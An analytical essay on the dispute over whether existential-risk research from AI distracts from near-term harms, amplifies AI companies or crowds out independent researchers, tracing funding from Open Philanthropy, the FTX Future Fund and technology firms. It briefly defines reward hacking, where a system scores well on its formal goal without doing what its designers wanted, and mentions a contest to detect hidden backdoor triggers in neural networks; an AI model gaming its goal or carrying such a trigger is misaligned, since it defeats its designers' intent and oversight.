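# Existential-risk research, industry influence and the public debate about AI

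## What the dispute is about and how evidence could settle it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies fund research on it. Critics hold that this research and the publicity around it draw attention away from near-term harms, which already occur or are close, such as bias, fraud, surveillance, job loss and misinformation. Many add that AI companies profit from talk of extinction. Defenders answer that concern for the two kinds of risk grows together, or that the companies keep independent researchers on both from being heard.

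In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon set off a typical round of the dispute by announcing on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, because Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* collected some of the replies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening politicians into rules that would protect it from competitors. Richard Seymour, writing from the radical left, called the exaggeration of AI threats a form of corporate hype. In November Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that he had "1,000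 other things" to worry about, including jobs, and that nobody would be able to discuss them if the panic settled on extinction. The linguist Emily Bender complained in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the news treats people from the industry as the experts, whether they praise AI or fear it, while critics go unheard.

### Three claims that people run together

These people sound as if they are on the same side. They are making at least three different claims.

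Mollick makes the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for near-term harms. People can make this claim without thinking the risk is imaginary, and Mollick himself said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". Sacks and Seymour make the amplification claim, that existential-risk research strengthens AI companies' standing, message or influence on rules. The reasoning is that a product that could end the world must be very powerful, so it is worth investing in and its builders must be the people to ask about it. Bender's complaint comes closest to the crowding-out claim, that company money and voices push independent research on either kind of risk out of the debate.

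Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If a foundation with no stake in any AI company pays for a campaign about engineered pandemics, and a newspaper drops its series on biased hiring software to cover it, there is distraction but no company gains. There is amplification without distraction if the warnings bring new readers to the whole subject of AI, so that hiring software gets more coverage than before, while parliaments start to invite chief executives as the people who understand the danger. If companies hire the best researchers on both pandemics and hiring software and bind them all to secrecy, independent work declines on both topics, including work on existential risk.

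The claims can also conflict. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* cites the extinction warnings as a reason to take power away from the companies. If enough readers react that way, the warnings hurt the companies and the amplification claim is false, even if those readers would otherwise have spent all the time they give to extinction on something else.

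Much of the confusion comes from the usual form of the argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Uuk is involved in the debate himself, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development.) In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public discussion toward the future, and it leads politicians to write bills about AI that doesn't exist yet. The argument concludes that such talk therefore distracts from present harms. But three of the four effects are amplification, and amplification leads to distraction only if any attention or money that one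 topic gains is lost by another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this premise. More investment in AI could pay for work on both kinds of risk, and a rule against a present harm may also lower a future one.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, defend a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the companies. They criticize longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, a 1% chance of an event that would prevent a trillion future lives counts as a loss of ten billion lives. That is more than everyone now alive, so it outweighs any harm to people in the present, and anyone who sets priorities this way will always put extinction first. I think the arithmetic is right, but it only shows what this method of ranking implies. Finding out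 whether funders and politicians follow the method requires evidence about how they set priorities. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many people who worry about extinction care about present harms too.

### Two research communities, and the people in both

AI safety is the research community that formed to prevent catastrophic failure or misuse of advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its technical agenda to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The problems on that agenda included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal goal without doing what its designers wanted, and supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways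 to do good, shaped the field from early on.

The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability and the present social effects of AI. It grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the data, the institution that bought the system, and whose interests the goal represented.

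Roytburg and Miller took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Judged by keywords, 2,874 of these were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics and 609 about both. About 83% of the co-authorship links joined people within one camp. Yet among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both keyword lists. This count is generous, because one ethics keyword in a series of safety papers is enough to class an author as mixed. Still, many people do at least a little work on both kinds of risk.

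Open hostility is rare in the papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score about 3,500 papers on how they treat the other field. (Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind.) Of these papers, 95.4% fell under "disengagement", which means they hardly engage with the other side, and only 32 openly attacked it, most of them from AI ethics. The exact number is uncertain because the researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately with the model's until they had read its reasons. Nobody could reconstruct the quarrel of September 2026 from the conference proceedings, because it goes on in newspapers, on social media and in front of legislators.

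In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that "AI safety" should cover all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, which many people in the field treat as marginal. They point out that the boundary of a field affects who collaborates with whom and whom officials consult as experts. The boundary also affects funding statistics, because AI safety looks less neglected if grants for privacy research count towards it.

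### How money shapes a debate when everyone is honest

All three claims could be true without anyone lying, but they require funding ties, meaning grants, salaries, investments, donated computing or privileged access that link a speaker to an interested party.

One way funders can influence the public debate without changing any researcher's opinion is through selection. In a hypothetical group of ten researchers, five think extinction is the main danger and five think discrimination is. A funder who fears extinction gives grants to the five who agree. Ten years later, those five have students, institutes and press officers, while the others have heavy teaching loads. A journalist looking for an expert now reaches a different set of people.

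Researchers then build careers where the grants are. A doctoral student who could work on either topic chooses the one with jobs, quite possibly out of real interest, since the better-funded topic also has livelier seminars.

Control over access is a less visible form of influence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide which outsiders may examine their systems beyond what the public version allows. This can affect research even when every finding is reported accurately, because a researcher who wants to keep her access may choose her questions with that in mind. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, review earlier work which argues that AI firms follow the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries in influencing research, by controlling data and computing, funding academic research and sponsoring academic events.

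People also move between organisations. A fellow goes to a legislator's office, an official joins a company, or a company researcher joins a government institute. Each brings a sense of which problems are serious and whom to call about them. Müller and Spielkamp complain about one such case, in which a fellowship programme placed an adviser with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI.

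Some speakers also hold shares in AI companies. This is the most obvious tie to the industry, but the direction of its influence is less clear. A warning about extinction may raise a company's value by advertising how powerful its product is, or lower it by inviting a ban.

This applies equally to foundations, ministries and technology companies, and to research on either bias or extinction.

### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

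Medicine has argued about funding ties for longer, and its definition of a conflict of interest is useful here. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines one as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary interest, such as the integrity of research. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences the person's judgment, so identifying one does not accuse anyone of bad motives. Career advancement and recognition are secondary interests too, but policies concentrate on money, mainly because it is easier to measure.

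People with a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge the work itself. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that many people who depend on a judgment can't check it, and that those who can may finish checking only after the damage is done. Small gifts can sway people's decisions, possibly without their noticing. So a funding tie is a good reason to ask for disclosure and for a second opinion from someone without the tie, but it isn't evidence that the first opinion was wrong.

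To show that funding biases researchers, a study would have to compare funded researchers with similar unfunded ones, or compare the same researchers before and after they were funded. The first comparison can mislead, because funders who choose researchers who already agree with them will produce the same difference without influencing anyone.

Motives are especially poor evidence in this dispute because people use the same fact to support opposite conclusions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that the most extreme concern often comes from the people who build the technology, and that the public disagrees about what this shows. Some take it as proof that the danger is serious, and others as proof that the companies want a slowdown because they can no longer afford the race.

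Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broad and a narrow definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó. The broad one covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. The narrow one covers only the process through which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that should control them. A charity that lobbies for an AI law could engage in capture only in the broad sense. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture does not require bribes. An agency that depends on companies for its technical knowledge may come to see the problem as they do.

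Tran and colleagues, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, point out that a company's support for a rule doesn't prove regulatory capture, because the public may have wanted the rule too. Their study examined one channel of influence, the written comments that US agencies invite on possible regulation. In 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters once the researchers adjusted for length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the idea that companies swamp regulators with technical material through comments. The study doesn't cover influence through private meetings, election money or the cited research itself, and it doesn't measure how the comments affected regulators.

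### What to look for, and what to compare it with

There are four places where one can measure attention, and the claims lead to different expectations in each.

| | If distraction is real | If amplification is real | If crowding-out is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public opinion** | People who meet extinction warnings care less about bias, fraud or jobs than similar people who don't | The warnings raise trust in AI companies, or willingness to let them shape the rules | People know the companies' account of the risks and little from independent researchers |
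| **News** | Warnings displace stories on near-term harms | Stories about the warnings present executives as authorities and their products as uniquely powerful | Company sources displace independent ones on both kinds of risk |
| **Research output** | Money and researchers leave near-term harms for existential risk | Existential-risk research lends companies credibility or favours remedies that suit them | Independent work shrinks, relative to company work, on both kinds of risk |
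| **Law** | Bills on extreme risks take the place of bills on present harms | Rules follow the wishes of leading companies, which cite existential risk | Proposals from both communities fail against company opposition |

The law row is hard to interpret because people who make the amplification claim disagree about which rules companies want. Some say that companies use existential risk to win self-regulation, which means weak rules, while Sacks says that they use it to win strict rules that only large firms can afford. If both weak and strict rules count as proof, the claim can't fail, so anyone who makes it should say beforehand which kind they expect. A count of "AI safety" laws would also combine measures with different aims. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, where safety includes protection from discrimination, with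 the Californian bill SB 1047, where it mostly means preventing mass casualties and enormous financial damage.

Comparing attention to near-term harms before and after a wave of warnings about existential risk doesn't show whether the warnings were a distraction, because interest in AI as a whole was rising at the same time. Suppose a newspaper used to run 100 stories a year on near-term harms and 10 on existential risk, and now runs 300 and 200. A defender of the warnings will say that coverage of near-term harms has tripled, while a critic will say that its share has fallen from 91% to 60%. Both are right, but neither figure shows whether the warnings drew attention away from near-term harms. That depends on how many near-term stories the paper would have run without the warnings. If it would have run 400, the warnings reduced coverage by 100 stories, and if it would have run 200, they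 increased it by 100.

Swoboda and colleagues use this kind of reasoning against the critics. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction also grew, but they find no evidence that the talk caused the investment. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot of late 2022, caused both. That seems right to me, but the same objection applies to part of their own case. They cite steady or growing search interest in AI ethics, and continued funding for ethics organisations, as signs that existential risk has not distracted anyone. ChatGPT could have increased that interest and funding enough to offset a loss caused by the warnings. The trends therefore rule out a collapse of interest in near-term harms, but not a smaller loss.

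For a better comparison, researchers can show a warning to a random half of a sample and nothing to the rest, as several survey experiments have done, so that the general boom in AI affects both halves alike. They can also compare news outlets or countries that a warning reached with similar ones that it didn't. Or they can look at fixed totals, such as a foundation's budget for the year or the hours in a legislative session, where more for one kind of risk means less for something else.

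## Who paid for existential-risk research up to 2022

Until about 2015, a few wealthy individuals paid for nearly all research on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) then became the field's main funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave even larger sums for a few months, until the exchange went bankrupt. Several of these funders also invested in the companies whose future products they feared.

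### The first patrons

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 essay that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Wang reads the essay as a sign that existential risk is part of how people think about AI, regardless of what any particular product does. Organised research on the problem began forty years later, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act according to human values, to his work there.

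Yudkowsky's first backers were a couple, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave MIRI more than $1 million over several years, starting in 2006. Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005. It was in a new school that the technology author James Martin had endowed to study the problems of the century. The institute worked on pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

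Few computer scientists took the subject seriously. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to how people react to someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Donors who waited for established researchers to approve would have funded very little, so the field grew from the people whom a handful of rich donors found convincing.

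In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about extinction. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the meeting a landmark for the safe development of AI. Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million the same month. By the summer it had divided about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, among 37 research teams. Many of the teams were at universities, so a computer scientist could now get money for safety research without joining Yudkowsky's circle. Musk co-founded OpenAI that December.

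Open Philanthropy's own AI grants grew quickly after that. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy became the main funder of Bostrom's institute in 2018, and in 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The most contested grant of these years went to an organization that later became a company.

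### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was giving OpenAI $30 million ($10 million a year for three years). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board of OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old, and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the same terms.

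OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through the partnership than through OpenAI's use of the money. It reasoned that AI that transforms society might arrive within twenty years, and that the organisations building the most advanced systems would then have far more influence over the outcome than those that only studied the risks. Few organisations fitted that description, and Open Philanthropy thought that OpenAI and DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014, fitted it best. It believed a funder with a place inside one of them could press for more safety research, get to know leading researchers and learn early about new developments.

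Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week to argue for alignment research, serious work on future policy problems and good basic research. He and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy disagreed with OpenAI about some things. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to be kept secret. OpenAI had since moved closer to that view.

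Open Philanthropy also hoped that the partnership would raise "the general profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk". It wanted safety researchers to benefit from OpenAI's standing, whereas people who make the amplification claim think that the researchers lend their standing to the company. Hoffman (2017) made that case in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, within weeks of the announcement. He reasoned that $30 million meant too little to OpenAI to explain why it would give up a board seat, so it must have wanted a public endorsement from the main funder of AI safety, an exchange he called "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

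The announcement gives Hoffman's premise some support. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had significant money from elsewhere. But OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy for research money, which suggests that the money mattered to it. Hoffman also inferred the motives of OpenAI's leaders from the size of the grant, without direct evidence. Both sides could have gained legitimacy, since a safety researcher looks more respectable with a friend at a leading laboratory and the laboratory looks more responsible with a safety funder on its board.

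At the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter for more than appearances, because Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable organisations largely on the views of its technical advisers. It said it had talked to several other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories, but it didn't say which advisers it had asked or whether Amodei and Christiano had stayed out of the decision. The ties were a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition, and readers know about them only because Open Philanthropy disclosed them.

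Open Philanthropy also planned to judge the partnership by whether it had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Two years later OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year in which the Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. His seat clearly didn't keep OpenAI from becoming a commercial company. It is much harder to say whether OpenAI would have spent less on safety without him, because other directors and employees shared some of his goals.

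### Donors who were also investors

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010, raised early money from Thiel's venture fund, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Thiel, Musk and Tallinn also paid for research on existential risk. Tallinn gave to MIRI and helped found both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

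Neither Thiel nor Musk appears to have funded warnings about AI to raise the value of his DeepMind shares. Thiel supported MIRI for years before DeepMind existed, so his stake in the company can't explain his first gifts. Musk invested in DeepMind before he gave to the Future of Life Institute, but by the time he gave, Google had bought the company and he no longer had a stake to protect.

The financial ties were closer at Anthropic. In 2021 Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. From then on Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most AI safety grants, owned part of a frontier developer. A halt to development would have cost him money, while a law that let only careful companies build advanced AI would have helped Anthropic, which presented itself as more careful than its competitors.

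Émile Torres, a former AI safety researcher who now criticises the field, thinks that these ties explain where the industry came from. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) records a conversation in which Torres said that Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind because they believed that machines more intelligent than people would decide the future of humanity, and that similar beliefs led to OpenAI and Anthropic. On this account, the profit motive is at most half of the explanation. If Torres is right, the existential-risk community gave the companies founders and early capital. This help would be far more direct than the amplification usually claimed, and it would not depend on whether the public finds talk of extinction impressive.

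Torres goes further, arguing that without these beliefs hardly anyone would now be talking about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of work. This is hard to test, but university researchers developed many of the basic methods of machine learning, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from researchers at Google, which had ordinary commercial reasons to improve its products. The beliefs probably explain why certain founders started certain companies and set such ambitious goals, but they are a weaker explanation for why the technology exists.

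### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX, was the best-known example of earning to give, the idea from effective altruism of taking a very well-paid job and donating much of the income. In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the forum entry *Future Fund*, the fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its team included William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who founded effective altruism.

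By June the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 went to AI, but they came to only $20 million, or 15% of the money. The fund put $30 million into preparation for pandemics and other catastrophes, and $34 million into effective altruism itself. Some of the $34 million may have indirectly led people to AI safety, since the movement recommended it as a career.

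In an unusual arrangement, the fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and let them propose grants to whomever they liked. The staff checked the proposals for possible harm and conflicts of interest and typically decided within 72 hours. These budget holders proposed 60 of the 76 AI grants, worth $11 million of the $20 million. Another 15 came from an open call for applications, and the staff found the remaining one themselves.

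The biggest AI grant the fund described was $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant on top of a language model. The fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for alignment theory, and up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students. It also put some money into near-term harms, giving $500,000 to a project that labels misinformation and faulty reasoning in news articles.

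The fund advertised its open call widely, received over 1,700 applications in three weeks and accepted 4% of them. It had hoped to attract company founders from outside its circle, but by its own account, most of the applications that interested it came from people who already worked on its priorities or belonged to the effective altruism community. Outsiders may have had less to offer on these topics, or reviewers may have preferred proposals written in familiar terms. Either way, insiders ended up with most of the opportunities even when the fund tried to prevent it.

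FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, 25 times what the Future Fund had given to AI projects by June. In total, FTX and the people around it gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations that worked on AI. Most of that total went into shares in Anthropic, a frontier developer, so citing it all as funding for AI safety research is misleading.

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 amid allegations of fraud. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that the Future Fund's team had resigned the day before in an open letter. They expected the fund to be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. At least one applicant had already turned down the fund's money. Max Roser, founder of the statistics site Our World in Data, told Fortune (2022) that his organisation had applied for a grant and been offered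 one, but that his trustees rejected it after making their own checks.

Recipients who had money in the bank had to decide whether to keep it. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, set its grant aside and in 2024 returned it to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs. The organisation acknowledged in *Funding from FTX* that this was an easy decision because it had spent little of the money and other donors were ready to replace it. Groups that had hired people for projects they would never have started without FTX had a harder choice. The estate also had two years in which it could sue them to recover the grants. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported in April 2023 that no recipient had yet received a formal demand.

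Anthropic kept its FTX money because FTX had bought shares, which the estate sold to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The charities became more dependent on the remaining funder, Open Philanthropy, which invited applications from organisations that had lost FTX money (Stern, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). Smaller donors included the Long-Term Future Fund, chaired by Bergal, whose *April 2023* (2023) lists a grant of $316,000 for MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. But this fund was also part of effective altruism, so applicants who failed to convince the movement's grantmakers had few other places to apply.

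### What Ahmed and colleagues found

Shazeda Ahmed began studying this community because of FTX. She had been meeting its members for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, and she told Hendrix she wanted to know what would happen when so much money reached a group that was already close-knit and well placed. In 2024 she published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal First Monday with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, all then at Princeton.

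*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography based on observing how the community works. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team started with the people and projects the Future Fund had paid for, and looked at what the community publishes about itself. She also interviewed members. The study's main claim is that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists the four practices that, according to Ahmed and her colleagues, sustain this community: forecasting, research, prize competitions, and online community building through web forums and career advice.

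The Future Fund's grants show how money can support both career advice and forecasting. Career advice comes mainly from 80,000 Hours, a website that ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed recalled that the site used to present AI safety as neglected because "everybody" worked on ethics, and said that it sends readers to jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. With the same aim, the Future Fund paid for more than 30 people to train or change careers. In forecasting, it invested $1 million in a prediction market that uses play money and offered up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known survey that asks AI researchers when machines will outperform people. Journalists and officials can quote the results of such surveys.

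Much of the research appears on web forums without peer review, and people build on each other's posts within days. The prizes were often small, but some reached well beyond the community. The fund provided $50,000 for a contest at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in which teams had to detect whether a neural network contained a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Anyone at the conference could enter, including people who had never heard of longtermism.

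This is convincing evidence of how people enter the field and why they stay, but weaker evidence that the field influences anyone else. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities such as AI ethics in depth, but those communities also have fellowships, conferences and foundations behind them. If both sides use similar methods and governments listen to only one, the methods can't explain the difference. Ahmed has since pointed out, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that about a fifth of the people on Time magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. This shows that editors consider them important, but not whether any law or budget would have been different without them. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, looked at the AI plan that a group of US senators published that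 May. It had a section on risks, but the headlines were about its emphasis on innovation.

The end of FTX was a rough test of whether the community depended on the Future Fund. In 2022 Ahmed asked her co-authors why the study would still matter if the community fell apart within a year. By 2024 she found the community "bigger than ever". It survived without the Future Fund, but this doesn't show that money was unimportant. Open Philanthropy offered to replace some of what was lost, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which made many more people interested in AI and its dangers.

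It is unclear whether the money changed what people worked on. Ahmed noted that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of teaching and didn't ask about the ideological project behind the grants. A professor who already studied how to fool image classifiers may have just done more of it. The first reviewers gave about 340 of the open-call applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund supported only 18% of those. A researcher with access to the fund's records could test the effect of the money by comparing the later work of the applicants who were funded with that of the roughly 280 who were not.

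Ahmed's interviews are evidence against the crudest version of the amplification claim. She found most of the people she spoke to very earnest, and not all of them called themselves effective altruists or longtermists. But she also told Overthink that those who want to stop AI development altogether are not particularly well funded. This gives critics of the field a stronger argument, because a donor can choose to fund positions that companies find acceptable even if every researcher is sincere.

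### The argument over insularity

Critics object that such a small, connected group is bad at noticing its own mistakes. In the Bay Area, funders, company employees and safety researchers share offices and houses, and some are in relationships with each other. Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano, for example, lived together in 2017. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, warns that a few ideas can dominate the field in such conditions. It gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to this work ignore mainstream conferences and journals and rediscover existing methods.

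Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers or were too busy.

Defenders reply that the field had little choice, because for about a decade hardly anyone else worked on the problem, government agencies had little interest in it, and donors who cared about extinction were almost the only ones who would pay. Under these conditions, one would expect a small field whose members all know each other. Some also defend the lack of formal review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science also has problems, such as overworked reviewers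 who have ChatGPT do their reviews.

The critics' peer review was not entirely independent either. Jenna Burrell, who edited the First Monday issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed each other's papers. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had resisted papers criticising the AI community's use of power, and that the editors wanted a more supportive process. Safety researchers who publish on their own forums could make a similar complaint about reviewers who thought them fringe. In both cases, outsiders' hostility is a good explanation for why the group turned to sympathetic readers, but it doesn't make those readers better at finding errors.

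A second reply is that concern about extinction predates the AI companies. Wiener wrote his essay half a century before DeepMind existed, and MIRI is ten years older than DeepMind. This refutes the idea that AI companies invented the fear of extinction to advertise their products. It doesn't refute Torres, whose argument depends on the concern coming first, and it doesn't show whether the companies later found the fear useful. The lack of other funders explains why the same few donors appear everywhere, but a researcher who disagrees with them still needs another source of money.

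*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a remedy that would not require new donors. Safety researchers would have to publish the materials behind their results and document how they tested those results, so that strangers with no reason to trust them could check the claims.

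## Technology-company money in AI ethics research, 2016 to 2022

Many critics of existential-risk research work in AI ethics, a field with its own funding ties. While Open Philanthropy was building up the field of AI safety, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other technology companies gave grants to professors who studied the social effects of AI, sponsored their conferences, and set up a joint organisation with civil rights groups. The public was turning against the companies in these years, especially after foreign agents had used Facebook to influence the 2016 US election. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused the companies of "ethics washing", or paying for academic research to create an illusion of action and so stall regulation. His accusation is similar to the amplification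 claim, but it concerns ethics rather than extinction.

### Counting the ties at four universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) tried to measure how common these ties were. They checked the websites and published CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to see whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Huawei and OpenAI. They recorded "unknown" if a professor's website gave too little information. They counted professors as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

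| Professors | Grant or award | None listed | Unknown | Share of known cases | Lowest and highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| At least one ethics paper (49) | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares, calculated from Abdalla and Abdalla's counts by assuming that none, then all, of the unknown professors had company money. They write that a majority (58%) of AI ethics faculty look to the companies for money, but this is 19 of the 33 whose funding they could establish. The true share is probably lower, because professors without ties are more likely to end up as unknown. One line about a Google award is enough to establish a tie, while ruling ties out takes a reasonably complete CV. Some professors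 may also leave company awards off their CVs, which would lower the reported share.

The professors with an ethics paper were no more likely to have company grants than AI professors in general, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists. Companies funded AI research broadly, including work by ethicists. Even so, this funding can give professors a conflict of interest when they judge the companies' products.

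Abdalla and Abdalla also used a much broader definition of a tie, which added company funding for a doctorate or postdoc and any past job, including internships and consulting. Of the 33 ethics professors with known histories, 32 (97%) had such a tie, compared with 88% of AI professors. If all 49 ethics professors are counted, the confirmed share is 65%. The definition includes even a summer internship fifteen years ago, which is weak evidence of influence. Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google and later co-wrote one of the harshest papers about its influence. He and his co-author don't question individual researchers' integrity. They argue that long and friendly contact with a company can shift a person's views without anyone intending it. This is plausible, but they didn't compare what professors with and without ties had written.

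### The comparison with tobacco

The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which tobacco companies recruited scientists to defend them. In 1954 the companies placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a committee to fund independent research. By 1986 its successor had spent over $130 million and claimed credit for nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually decided what to fund. They turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, and paid for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

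A company can benefit from supporting sound science by steering it toward questions that don't threaten its product. Abdalla and Abdalla think something similar happened to research on fairness, where there are many papers on how to define a fair algorithm mathematically but few on whether the police or the courts should use the algorithm at all.

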